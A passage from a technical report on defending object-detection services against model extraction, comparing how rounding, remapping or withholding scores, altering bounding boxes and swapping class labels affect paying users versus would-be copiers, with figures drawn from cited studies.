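| Picture frame | 0.621 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tire | 0.559 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Door | 0.516 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

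With unrounded scores, a user with a threshold of 0.6 keeps four detections. Rounding to the nearest tenth adds the tire, while rounding down to a tenth keeps the same four. Rounding down never changes which detections are kept if the threshold is a multiple of 0.1, but it can at other thresholds. For example, a user with a threshold of 0.62 loses the second wheel and the picture frame under either method.

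Rounding also creates ties, which can affect mAP. Suppose an image contains one bicycle, and the detector returns a correct box with a score of 0.84 and a wrong one with 0.76. The average precision is 1. After rounding to the nearest tenth, both scores are 0.8, and if the evaluation software ranks the wrong box first, the average precision is 0.5.

Rounding confidence scores to one decimal place does little to hinder a copier. If the copier filters detections by a confidence threshold that is a multiple of 0.1, the filter works as before when the service rounds down, and nearly as well when it rounds to the nearest tenth. When Tang and colleagues rounded all probabilities to one decimal place, the accuracy of the best copy fell by 0.5 to 5 percentage points across their four classifiers. The effect on detectors is probably smaller, because rounding a classifier's response turns every probability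 below 0.05 into zero and so removes much of the information about less likely classes, which a detector does not return anyway.

### Order-preserving remapping

A service can also pass the scores through a function that keeps their order, such as squaring. Since mAP depends only on the order within each class, the service can even use a different function for each class without changing it. Take the three bicycles from the earlier mAP example:

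| Detection | IoU | Original score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle A | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Bicycle B | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bicycle C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The alteration keeps the boxes in the same order, so the average precision at an IoU of 0.5 remains 0.56. But a user with a confidence threshold of 0.5 used to receive all three boxes and now loses bicycle C, which has the best box. That user's precision drops from 2/3 to 1/2 and recall from 2/3 to 1/3. A service that checked only mAP would miss this loss.

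mAP stays the same only if the service treats all images alike, because average precision ranks the detections from the whole test set together. If the service squared the scores in some images only, a correct detection at 0.8 would drop to 0.64 and fall behind a wrong one at 0.7 in another image. The responses must also contain the same detections as before. Google's list has at most ten results by default, so raising the scores of one class before the service cuts the list could push out objects of another class.

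Users can undo the damage by adjusting their thresholds, in this case from 0.5 to 0.25. They can calculate the new value if the service publishes the function, or find it by testing several thresholds on labelled images. The copier can do the same. *Pseudo-labeling for Scalable 3D Object Detection* (Caine, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021) describes training new detectors on the output of existing ones, using laser scans from self-driving cars. A threshold of 0.5 worked well for most models, but some pedestrian detectors gave systematically low scores, although nobody had altered them, and a threshold of 0.3 improved the results. The researchers chose thresholds by measuring accuracy on labelled validation data.

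Remapping scores with an order-preserving function does not change which detections score highest, so a copier without labelled images could still keep a fixed share of the top detections in each class. Remapping therefore does the most lasting harm to users who need the score's value, such as those who read 0.9 as a 90% chance that the detection is correct.

### Lowering high scores at random

Li and colleagues suggest a more aggressive defence against MEAOD but do not test it. The service would randomly replace some detections' high scores with low ones. A copier who automatically discards low-scoring detections would lose these objects, and the copy would learn to treat them as background. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may also affect ordinary users.

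Suppose a photograph shows ten cars, and the detector finds all of them with scores above 0.8. The service then lowers two of the scores to 0.2. If a user and a copier both discard detections that score below 0.5, each is left with eight cars, as if the service had removed the other two from the response.

The user's recall at that threshold drops from 100% to 80%, but average precision barely changes. If the response also contains two wrong detections with scores of 0.4 and 0.3, the two cars whose scores were lowered now rank below them, and average precision falls only from 1 to 0.97.

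For the copier, this is the same as training on data with missing boxes. In Ryoo and colleagues' tests, removing 20% of the boxes did little harm, though this evidence is indirect.

The defence would work better if copiers used higher thresholds than users. If users had a threshold of 0.3 and copiers one of 0.7, lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.5 would hide the object only from copiers. High thresholds are common when people train detectors on machine-made labels, and *Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known methods as examples. But copiers choose their threshold after receiving the responses, so they can lower it if they accept more wrong detections.

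Yang and colleagues also describe zero-gating, which keeps uncertain detections in the training data but gives them zero weight in the loss. In their experiments, it applies to detections with scores from 0.25 to 0.5. The loss neither rewards nor penalises the new detector for finding these objects. A copier who used zero-gating with a lower limit of, say, 0.1 would lose the labels of the two cars but would not teach the copy that they were background.

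Losing labels in this way seems to harm the new detector only when many labels are lost. When Yang and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.5 to 0.75, which gave more detections zero weight, the new detectors' mAP50:95 fell only modestly. At a limit of 0.85, it fell by 0.034 to 0.046, depending on the size of the detector. To cause a drop that large, a service would probably have to lower a large share of its scores, and its users would notice.

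The service would also have to make the same choice every time it received the same image. If it made a new choice for each request and lowered 20% of scores, a copier could submit every image twice and keep the higher score for each object, leaving only 4% of objects with a lowered score. Tang and colleagues make their classifier defence repeatable for this reason, as do Ullah and Khojasteh.

### Withholding scores

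A service can withhold confidence scores and return only labels and boxes. It must then choose one threshold for all users, who can no longer choose their own balance between missed objects and false alarms. If Google withheld the scores for its bicycle photograph, the door, scored 0.516, would look as reliable as the bicycle, scored 0.887. The service would also have to shuffle the detections, because sorting them by score reveals their ranking.

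Koda and Morikawa tested copies trained without scores. Their main subject is a watermark, but they also trained ordinary copies on unaltered responses for comparison. Their simulated service returned only labels and boxes. They also trained models of the same design on the same images with true labels. The mAP50 values were:

| Dataset | Target detector | Model trained on true labels | Copy trained without scores |
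|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 0.7075 | 0.7135 | 0.6738 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9660 | 0.8234 | 0.8241 |
| Subset of COCO | 0.6482 | 0.5309 | 0.5229 |

On Pascal VOC, the copy trained on the target's responses scored 0.040 lower than a model trained on true labels. The gap was 0.008 on COCO, and there was no loss on traffic signs. The target's mistakes contributed to these gaps, so the missing scores cannot have caused all of the loss. On traffic signs and COCO, both the copies and the models trained on true labels scored well below the target. They used a smaller network than the target, and for traffic signs they had only 692 training images, compared with the target's 3,298.

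The test was easier for the copier in one respect, because the images came from the same datasets as the target's training data. When Koda and Morikawa used COCO images to copy the Pascal VOC detector, the copy's mAP was only 0.396. Finding suitable images evidently matters much more than having confidence scores.

Koda and Morikawa showed that a copy trained without confidence scores can perform nearly as well as one trained on true labels. They did not train copies with scores, so they did not measure how much scores would have helped. The OD-Copycat attack does not need scores either. Withholding scores would prevent MEAOD from filtering out doubtful detections, but the service's own threshold already removes some of these.

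### What scores are worth to a copier

The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Yang and colleagues used SAM 3, a large general-purpose vision model, to label photographs of waste, then trained small detectors on those labels. This resembles model extraction, except that the small detectors were also trained on true labels for about 5% of the images.

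Yang and colleagues counted every label equally in one version and, in another, multiplied each label's contribution to the loss by its score, so a label with a score of 0.9 counted three times as much as one with 0.3. This weighting raised the small detector's mAP50:95 from 0.489 to 0.503, and adding zero-gating raised it to 0.505, a total gain of about 3%. The gain comes from a single dataset and may be partly due to chance. The version with equal weights also used scores to discard detections below 0.25, so the full value of having scores may be somewhat higher. Label quality mattered far more. The small detector reached only 0.327 when SAM 3 labelled the photographs without first training on the 5% with true labels.

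Caine and colleagues tried two ways of using scores as "soft labels", which tell the new detector how certain each label is, but neither improved the results. In contrast, *Humble Teachers Teach Better Students for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) reports that, on photographs from COCO, soft labels gave a much higher mAP than ordinary labels, which the detector treats as simply correct.

The disagreement probably comes from differences in what the soft labels contain. According to the survey *Semi-supervised Object Detection* (2023), the Humble Teacher method uses probabilities and box adjustments for every class, across many candidate regions. *Towards Few-Annotation Learning for Object Detection* (2023) describes training on a detector's raw output, before non-maximum suppression and the confidence threshold, because these steps make the labels less varied. A commercial service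 that returns one score per box supplies almost none of this information.

A single score per box therefore probably raises a copy's mAP by only a few percent, and altering or withholding the score can lower it by little more than that unless doing so also hides objects. Starting to return full class probabilities or unfiltered candidate boxes would help copiers more than altering or withholding the score would hinder them, because it would give them the kind of information that made soft labels effective.

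## Altering bounding boxes

A bounding box gives a service more to alter than a confidence score does, because it consists of four coordinates and the copy has to learn all of them. A service can change them in four ways:

- Jitter moves each edge by a small random amount.
- Rounding moves each edge to the nearest line of a grid, for example one with a line every 10 pixels.
- Scaling enlarges or shrinks the box about its centre.
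- Shifting moves the whole box without changing its size.

Jittering or rounding boxes causes mostly random errors, which largely cancel out in training, whereas scaling or shifting every box the same way causes a systematic error.

### The effect of each alteration on IoU

Suppose the original box fits the object perfectly and has width w and height h. If the service multiplies both sides by d, with d above 1, the original box lies inside the new one. The two boxes share an area of wh and together cover d²wh, so the IoU is 1/d². The IoU is 0.907 if both sides grow by 5% and 0.694 if they grow by 20%. If d is below 1, the new box lies inside the original and the IoU is d².

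If the service shifts a box of width w and height h sideways by a fraction a of its width, the original and shifted boxes overlap over an area of (1 − a)wh and together cover (1 + a)wh. Their IoU is therefore (1 − a)/(1 + a), or 0.667 for a shift of 20%.

Jitter makes the IoU vary from box to box. For small changes, the IoU is roughly 1 minus the sum of the four edge movements, each as a fraction of the box's width or height. Normally distributed jitter with a standard deviation of 5% moves each edge by 4% on average, so this approximation gives an average IoU of 0.84. The true average is about 0.86.

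The effect of rounding depends on the object's position and size. On a 10-pixel grid, a box that runs from 104 to 196 horizontally and from 58 to 147 vertically becomes 100 to 200 and 60 to 150, with an IoU of 0.87. A smaller box, from 104 to 122 and from 58 to 72, becomes 100 to 120 and 60 to 70, and its IoU is only 0.55. An object narrower than the grid spacing can end up with a width of zero. The service could prevent this by always rounding outwards, but that would enlarge nearly every box, a systematic error that a copy can learn.

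For a box that was perfect to begin with, the alterations meet these requirements:

| Alteration | IoU | At least 0.5 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge both sides by 2% | 0.961 | yes | yes | yes |
| Enlarge both sides by 5% | 0.907 | yes | yes | no |
| Enlarge both sides by 20% | 0.694 | yes | no | no |
| Shrink both sides by 5% | 0.903 | yes | yes | no |
| Shrink both sides by 20% | 0.640 | yes | no | no |
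| Shift by 5% of the width | 0.905 | yes | yes | no |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 0.667 | yes | no | no |
| Shift by 20% of width and height | 0.471 | no | no | no |
| Jitter of 5% | 0.86 on average | nearly always | usually | rarely |

A requirement of 0.95 allows a box to be enlarged or shifted sideways by only about 2.5%. At 0.75, a box can be enlarged by up to about 15%, shrunk by 13% or shifted sideways by 14%.

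A real detector's own errors use up part of this margin. Suppose the original box is 12% too large or too small in both width and height, which still satisfies a user who needs an IoU of 0.75. The next table gives the IoU after each alteration and, in brackets, the strictest of the three requirements that the altered box still meets.

| Alteration | Original 12% too large | Original 12% too small |
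|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 (0.75) | 0.774 (0.75) |
| Enlarge by 5% | 0.723 (0.5) | 0.854 (0.75) |
| Enlarge by 20% | 0.554 (0.5) | 0.897 (0.75) |
| Shrink by 5% | 0.883 (0.75) | 0.699 (0.5) |
| Shrink by 20% | 0.803 (0.75) | 0.496 (none) |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 0.797 (0.75) | 0.774 (0.75) |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 0.589 (0.5) | 0.610 (0.5) |

Enlarging by 5% is harmless for a perfect box at this requirement, but it makes the oversized box fail and improves the undersized one. These effects might cancel out, because Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*, found that three common detectors draw boxes too large about as often as too small.

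They do not cancel when the enlargement is large. Strafforello and colleagues multiplied the area of every box from a Faster R-CNN detector by 1.5, which lengthens each side by 22%. A perfect box would then have an IoU of 0.667 and still count as correct at a threshold of 0.5. But on COCO, mAP50 fell from 0.541 to 0.384, and mAP50:95 fell from 0.367 to 0.055. Shrinking the area to two thirds had almost the same effect. A service therefore has to test an alteration on its detector's actual boxes, because the formulas for perfect boxes underestimate the loss of accuracy.

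### What misplaced boxes do to training

The evidence here is again indirect, because it comes from detectors trained on faulty annotations. Wang and colleagues jittered COCO's training boxes by adding normally distributed noise to each edge independently. With a standard deviation of 10% of the object's width or height, the noise lowered mAP50:95 on COCO's test images from 0.389 to 0.336 for FCOS and from 0.378 to 0.337 for Faster R-CNN, similar to the earlier results.

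Wang and colleagues also had people redraw the boxes in about 12,000 images, telling them only that others should be able to tell which object each box marked. Training on these loose boxes instead of the originals lowered the scores of FCOS from 0.228 to 0.212 and Faster R-CNN from 0.233 to 0.218. The human errors were mostly centred on zero and grew with the size of the object. Jitter proportional to object size therefore closely resembles careless annotation, which many training methods can already tolerate.

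Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Object Detection With Inaccurate Bounding Boxes*, tested larger errors. At a noise level of 20%, they shifted each box by a random amount of up to 20% of its width and height, and changed its width and height by up to 20% as well. Every value in the range was equally likely. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, applied the same noise to AI-TOD-v2.0, a set of aerial images whose objects average only 12.7 pixels in size. The mAP50 values for Faster R-CNN, which Zhu and colleagues had adapted to tiny objects, were:

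| Noise level | Pascal VOC | AI-TOD-v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.450 |
| 10% | 0.763 | 0.440 |
| 20% | 0.712 | 0.393 |
| 30% | 0.601 | 0.290 |
| 40% | 0.425 | 0.154 |

At 30%, the aerial detector lost 36% of its mAP50, compared with 22% for the Pascal VOC detector. Zhu and colleagues report that 30% noise nearly halved an FCOS detector's score on the stricter mAP50:95 metric. In the same study, missing and invented labels had much less effect, lowering the score by less than 0.02 even at a level of 60%.

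Small errors do little harm, but the damage grows quickly above 20%. One reason is that badly misplaced boxes also disrupt the learning of classes. *Noisy Annotation Refinement for Object Detection* (2021) explains that these boxes supply image regions that do not match the label. For example, Faster R-CNN normally requires a candidate box to have an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled box to count as an object, so if the labelled box is far enough off, a candidate that fits the real object well counts as background.

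As with the milder jitter, this noise hurts users before it hurts the copier. At 20% noise, the average altered box has an IoU of only about 0.67 with the original, and most boxes fall below 0.75. When Liu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with this noise, its mAP at an IoU of 0.75 fell by only 23%, from 0.409 to 0.314. At 40% noise, its mAP50:95 fell from 0.379 to 0.103, but few customers would pay for such boxes, because the average one overlaps the original by less than half.

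A copier may tolerate even more noise in the boxes. *Breast Mass Detection with Faster R-CNN* (2021) concludes that boxes "do not need to be very precise for training to be effective". At extreme noise levels, changing the rule that matches candidates to labels improved the results. A copier could make that change without knowing how the service alters its boxes.

### Small objects and fixed errors in pixels

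A fixed error in pixels takes up a larger share of a small object. Shifting a box sideways by 2 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.96 if the object is 100 pixels wide, but to 0.67 if it is 10 pixels wide. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021) gives IoUs that match shifts of one and four pixels both sideways and downwards. Going from the smaller shift to the larger lowers the IoU from 0.90 to 0.65 for an object of 36 by 36 pixels, and from 0.53 to 0.06 for one of 6 by 6 pixels.

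Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Robust Tiny Object Localization with Flows*, measured the effect on training. They moved the centres of the training boxes in AI-TOD, an earlier version of the aerial dataset, by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. An FCOS detector's mAP fell by 40% overall and by 67% for the smallest objects. The 67% drop is relative to a low starting score, since detectors find few of these objects even with the original labels.

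Proportional errors lower the IoU equally for small and large objects, because the IoU formulas contain only fractions of the width and height. Enlarging a box's width and height by 5% gives an IoU of 0.907 for both a distant pedestrian and a lorry that fills the image. Training on boxes with proportional errors also reduced accuracy by similar amounts across object sizes. With Wang and colleagues' 10% jitter, FCOS lost about 13% of its mAP50:95 on each of small, medium and large objects. Liu and colleagues found similar losses for all three groups, and in Zhu and colleagues' aerial images, 20% noise reduced accuracy by between 25% and 32% in each group.

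Even so, the aerial detector lost more than the Pascal VOC detector at every noise level in the table. Zhu and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to a shortage of good training positions. A detector typically examines an image at points several pixels apart, so only a few may fall on a tiny object, and a displaced box can exclude the best of them. The two datasets differ in other ways, so object size may not explain the whole gap.

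Jittering or shifting boxes by a fixed number of pixels, like rounding them to a fixed grid, does the most harm to copies that must detect tiny objects, but also to users who need to detect such objects. A service could scale the alteration to the object's size or alter only large boxes, perhaps just for accounts it suspects of copying.

### Why a uniform enlargement is easy to undo

Enlarging every box seems the most promising alteration, because the error is systematic. If a copy learned to make each side 22% too long, its mAP50:95 against accurate boxes would probably drop about as sharply as in Strafforello and colleagues' test. But the copier can reverse a uniform enlargement with a single number. If the copier draws accurate boxes around 100 objects and the target's own errors in width vary by about 10%, the copier can estimate the enlargement to within about one percentage point by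 averaging the ratios of the target's widths to the accurate ones. Dividing all widths and heights by that average restores the original boxes, apart from any that the service cut off at the image border.

The copier may not need to correct the boxes one by one. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (Zhou, He et al., 2026) assumes that annotators share an average error in how tightly they draw boxes. During training, its method compares each predicted box with three versions of the label: the original, one that is α pixels wider and taller, and one that is α pixels narrower and shorter. The loss is 1 minus the highest of the three IoUs, so a prediction that matches the corrected version incurs no loss. A second variant uses a separate α for each range of object sizes. Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy with several detectors, including YOLOv11n.

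They did not test the method on deliberate enlargement. Because it accepts the faulty label as readily as the corrected one, a copier still needs some accurate boxes to find the best α. The second variant suggests, however, that a service gains little by enlarging small and large objects by different amounts. Unpredictably varying enlargement would be harder to estimate but would partly average out, and a copier could also correct boxes with a segmentation model, which traces the outline of each object. Enlarging only a few selected objects may be more useful as a watermark than for making the copy worse.

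### Users who need only a rough location

People who look at boxes on a screen tolerate large errors in the boxes' positions. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) asked people to count sea creatures in aquarium photographs. Their counts were off by 1.5 on average with accurate boxes and by 1.3 when every box was shifted until its IoU was 0.5. The difference was not significant, and people trusted the system no less. But they took 29.7 seconds per image instead of 17.0, so a customer who pays staff to check images would notice that the work was slower. Removing half the boxes or adding as many false ones did reduce accuracy.

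Viewers also mind some errors more than others. In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (Strafforello, Rajasekar et al., 2022), people compared boxes that were too large with boxes that were too small but had the same IoU. They preferred the large ones at IoUs of 0.3 to 0.7, and most had no preference at 0.9. For objects with a distinct front and back, they preferred a shifted box that covered the front. In the later test with real detectors, people even preferred boxes with 1.5 or 2 times the original area over the unaltered ones. Moderate enlargement is therefore the safest choice for these users. If the service enlarges boxes too much, boxes in a crowd cover neighbouring people, and viewers can no longer tell which box belongs to which person.

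### Users who measure or crop

For users who measure objects, a 5% enlargement makes a 100-millimetre part appear 105 millimetres long and adds about 10% to its apparent area. Averaging many measurements does not remove the error, but a user who measures a part of known size will discover it and can then correct for it, as a copier would. Jitter is noticeable even without a part of known size, because repeated photographs of the same part give different lengths. A shift does not change the measured size but puts the part in the wrong place, which is a problem if a robot arm has to pick it up.

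Some users need the outlines of objects and use bounding boxes to guide the training of a segmentation model. *Prompt learning with bounding box constraints for medical image segmentation* (2025) tests this approach on medical scans, displacing box edges at random by up to 5% of the image size. It measures accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. At the highest noise level, the score fell from 92% to 85% on the HC18 dataset, from 90% to 68% for the left ventricle of the heart and from 83% to 58% for the spleen. Because the displacement depended on the size of the image and not the object, it probably reduced accuracy more for objects that fill less of the image.

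Users who crop objects out of photographs, for example to read number plates, are most vulnerable to shrinking and shifting. Shrinking a box's width and height by 10% removes 5% at each edge, enough to cut into the first and last characters, and a sideways shift of 10% cuts off a tenth of the plate. Enlarging the box cuts nothing off, but if its width and height each grow by 20%, 31% of the crop lies outside the original box. Users can protect themselves by adding a margin to every crop. Without one, they will notice missing characters or more reading errors.

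### Users who track objects through video

Tracking software links the detections in successive frames into a path for each object. *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) describes SORT, a common method that predicts where each box will be in the next frame and matches the predictions to the new detections by IoU. A constant enlargement hardly disturbs the matching, because it affects the boxes equally in every frame and leaves their centres in place. A constant shift moves the whole path but leaves the speed correct.

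Jitter is much worse, because objects move so little between frames. Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Observation-Centric SORT*, report average movements of 1.93 pixels sideways and 0.65 pixels vertically in MOT17, a collection of pedestrian videos. If each measured position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the speed calculated from two successive frames has an error of √2σ. A pedestrian 50 pixels wide with 5% jitter on each edge has a position error of 1.8 pixels and a speed error of 2.5 pixels per frame, which exceeds the average movement. If the pedestrian then disappears behind a pillar for 10 frames, the predicted position is off by about 25 pixels, half the person's width. Trackers reduce this error by combining more than two frames, but Cao and colleagues found that the error still causes problems during such gaps.

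When the error in an object's bounding box changes from frame to frame, parked cars seem to tremble and people receive a new identity when they reappear. The service cannot easily prevent the trembling by giving each object the same error throughout a video, because it receives separate images and does not know which detections show the same object. Rounding boxes to a 10-pixel grid, by contrast, makes a pedestrian who moves 2 pixels per frame seem to stand still for about five frames and then jump.

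*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) simulated unstable boxes for software that tracks pedestrians in three dimensions. Each track had a lasting error that occasionally changed, plus a smaller random error in every frame. As the errors grew, most of the trackers fell further behind a reference tracker that had access to the pedestrians' true identities and movements. The study also removed some detections at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the boxes. The results show that the effect of an alteration depends on the customer's tracking software, which the service provider usually does not know.

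## Altering class labels

A service can shift a box by two pixels, but it cannot make a class label slightly wrong. It can only replace the label with a false one, replace it with a vaguer one, or leave the object out. These are the main options:

| Alteration | Example | What the user loses at once | What the copy fails to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swap | A van becomes "dog" | The right label for each swapped object | Very little, given enough data |
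| Swap for a similar class | A van becomes "truck" | The same, but the error is harder to notice | The difference between the two classes, if nearly half the labels are wrong |
| Broader category | A van becomes "vehicle" | The difference between vans and other vehicles | The same difference |
| Withheld rare class | No detection for a wheelchair | Every object of that class | The whole class |

### The limit of random swapping

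Suppose the target detector knows K classes, and the service swaps each label with probability p, choosing evenly among the other K − 1 classes. Of a large number of vans, a share of 1 − p keep the label "van", and each wrong class receives a share of p/(K − 1). "Van" remains the most common label as long as

1 − p > p/(K − 1), which simplifies to p < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 50% for two classes, 95% for 20 classes and 98.75% for the 80 classes of COCO. If a service with 20 classes swapped 90% of its labels, it would label only 10% of vans correctly, but each wrong class would receive under 5% of them, so a copier with unlimited data could still learn the right answer. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves this limit for classifiers, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves it for another family of training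 methods.

At the limit, all labels are equally common, as if the service had chosen each one at random. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *D-ADD*, returning random labels only to accounts that looked suspicious. The accuracy of a copy of a ten-class model fell from 89% to 10%, the same as guessing. A service cannot do this to all its customers, because random labels are useless.

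### Why copies suffer before the limit

With limited data, swaps harm a copy well below the limit because they make the right label stand out less. Suppose that, without alterations, the target labels a certain kind of vehicle "van" in a share a of cases and "truck" in a share b. After random swapping, the gap between the two shares shrinks from a − b to κ(a − b), where

κ = 1 − pK/(K − 1).

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call this kind of ratio the relative signal strength. They show that the error caused by having limited data is at most roughly proportional to 1/(κ√n), where n is the number of training examples. To keep this bound the same, a copier needs 1/κ² times as much data. For 20 classes, this gives:

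| Swap probability | κ | Data needed, relative to no swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.79 | 1.6 times |
| 40% | 0.58 | 3.0 times |
| 60% | 0.37 | 7.4 times |
| 90% | 0.05 | 361 times |

These are worst-case figures, but they show why a service could make copying expensive long before it made copying impossible.

Swapping labels affects easily confused classes sooner, because the gap between their label frequencies is already small. If the target labels a certain kind of vehicle a van 55% of the time and a truck 45% of the time, about 400 examples are enough for the gap to reach two standard deviations. With 40% of labels swapped, it takes about 740. Rare classes are also vulnerable. If a copier has five pictures of wheelchairs and the service swaps 40% of labels, there is a 12% chance that "wheelchair" will not be the most common label among them.

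Experiments on classifiers confirm that enough data can make up for many wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the labels were right, compared with 10% by chance, yet the network was more than 90% accurate. To reach 90%, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled examples when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The researchers added wrong labels without removing any correct ones. A service that swaps labels also reduces the number of correct ones, which they found more harmful than adding wrong ones.

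Wrong class labels also affect how well a copied detector finds objects. Ryoo and colleagues estimated how much mAP50 their detector would gain if each type of mistake were eliminated. After training with 20% wrong classes, the possible gain from correcting classes rose from 0.038 to 0.048. The gain from correcting box positions also rose, from 0.070 to 0.076, as did the gain from finding missed objects, from 0.080 to 0.087.

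### Similar classes and consistent swaps

If every swapped "van" label becomes "truck", the wrong labels all fall in one class instead of being spread over many, so "van" remains the most common label only while p is below 50%, however many classes there are.

*Noisy Annotation Refinement for Object Detection* tested both kinds of swap on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes. The one-directional swaps replaced a label with the next class on the list, whether or not the two looked alike. The mAP50 values were:

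| Labels swapped | Random class | Next class on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.742 | 0.763 |
| 40% | 0.703 | 0.617 |

At 20%, swapping in one direction was no more harmful than swapping at random. At 40%, close to the limit, it was much more harmful. A training method that repairs suspicious labels raised the one-directional results to 0.798 at 20% and 0.698 at 40%, so it could not fully undo the damage at the higher rate. But a service that called 40% of vans trucks would lose most of the customers who care about the difference.

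Choosing a similar class mainly makes the alteration harder to notice. A user will complain if a car is labelled "dog", and a copier can delete such labels automatically, but "truck" looks like an ordinary mistake. Similar classes may also make errors harder to correct. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) looked for mistakes in labels that people had given to small photographs. For each mislabelled image, it took the closest class other than the given one as the likely correction. This was right for 77–93% of the wrong labels in a dataset with ten classes, but for only 39–65% in one with 100 classes, many of them closely related.

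If the detector always swaps one label for another, such as calling every van a truck, a copy learns the swap as faithfully as any other label, but every user receives the error too. More data does not help the copier, because the detector's responses never label a van correctly.

A service might label every van a truck. If it also labels every truck a van, it has only swapped two names, and a copier who looks at a few pictures will notice and can swap them back. If trucks keep their label, renaming can't separate the two classes, because they now share one label. "Truck" is then a misleading name for a broader category, and the service could withhold just as much by truthfully answering "vehicle".

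### Training that tolerates wrong labels

A copier could use a training method designed for noisy annotations. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) designed one for data with both wrong classes and misplaced boxes in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*. Their evidence is indirect because they studied annotation noise, not altered responses.

The detector has two classification parts that start from different random values. For each training object, the method moves the box towards a position where their predictions agree and neither predicts background. It then averages their class predictions with the given label, sharpens the average to raise the probability of the leading class, and trains the detector on the result instead of the original label. The method needs no accurate annotations for training, although Li, Xiong and colleagues used some to choose its settings.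 It increases training time by about 24%.

They tested it on Pascal VOC, swapping up to 60% of labels for random other classes and moving box edges by up to 20% or 40% of the object's width or height. The mAP50 values on clean test labels were:

| Box noise | Training | No labels swapped | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 0.782 | 0.729 | 0.693 | 0.621 |
| None | Noise-resistant | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
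| 20% | Ordinary | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.669 | 0.612 |
| 20% | Noise-resistant | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.748 | 0.719 |
| 40% | Ordinary | 0.593 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.459 |
| 40% | Noise-resistant | 0.719 | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.645 |

With accurate boxes and 40% of labels swapped, noise-resistant training did almost as well as ordinary training on clean data (0.777 against 0.782). Swapping that many labels would therefore ruin the service for customers but barely reduce the performance of a copy trained this way. Adding heavy box noise made the damage harder to undo, but at the 40% level the average altered box had an IoU of only 0.45 with the original.

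Another of their experiments resembles model extraction more closely. They trained a weak detector on a tenth of COCO's labelled training images, used it to label 123,000 other images, and trained new detectors on the result. The weak detector had an mAP50 of 0.405, while the new detectors reached 0.415 with ordinary training and 0.465 with the noise-resistant method. A copy can therefore outperform its target, even though the target's mistakes are not purely random.

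### Label flipping tested against extraction

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, tested random label changes against actual copiers. Their study does not concern detectors. It concerns graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as the papers in a citation network or the products in an online shop. The service returned only a class label and changed 10% of its answers at random. The copier had 100 queries. The accuracy of the best copy on five datasets was:

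| Dataset | Original model | Copy, no defence | Copy, 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| CS | 93.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Physics | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

The copies lost between 0.5 and 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. On the first four datasets, accuracy for users would have fallen by about nine points, because nearly every changed answer had been correct. In a separate test with only ten queries, the accuracy of a copy trained on the Pubmed dataset fell from 67.0% to 57.2%. Repeated runs varied by six or seven points, so the size of this drop is uncertain, but it fits the expectation that swaps do more harm when data is scarce.

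Much heavier swapping does work on graph models. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) raised the swap probability towards 100% as a customer's queries covered more of the network. On a dataset with three classes, this cut the accuracy of copies from 85–88% to 30–37%, about the level of guessing. As with random labels for suspicious accounts, this is practical only because most customers never receive heavily swapped labels.

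### Withholding rare classes

A service could stop reporting a few rare classes, for example wheelchairs in street scenes. The copy would then receive no examples of wheelchairs and would learn to treat them as background.

If a detector withholds a class, users lose that class completely, although the average accuracy may still look acceptable. For a detector with 20 classes and an average precision of 0.60 for each, withholding one lowers the mAP only to 0.57. In software that warns drivers about people in the road, the errors behind that small drop could be the most dangerous ones.

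The copier can get labels for a withheld class without the service. MEAOD already searches the web for images of scarce classes. The service would return nothing useful for these images, but the copier could label a few hundred by hand or use a general-purpose detector that finds objects by name. Withholding a class therefore works best when outsiders cannot easily recognise it, as with a rare defect in a machine part.

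If the service omits a class without telling users, they will take an empty response to mean that no object of that class is present. If it tells them, it is selling a detector with fewer classes. Reporting a wheelchair under a broader category such as "road user" would keep the bounding box, so users would still know that something was there.

### Broader categories

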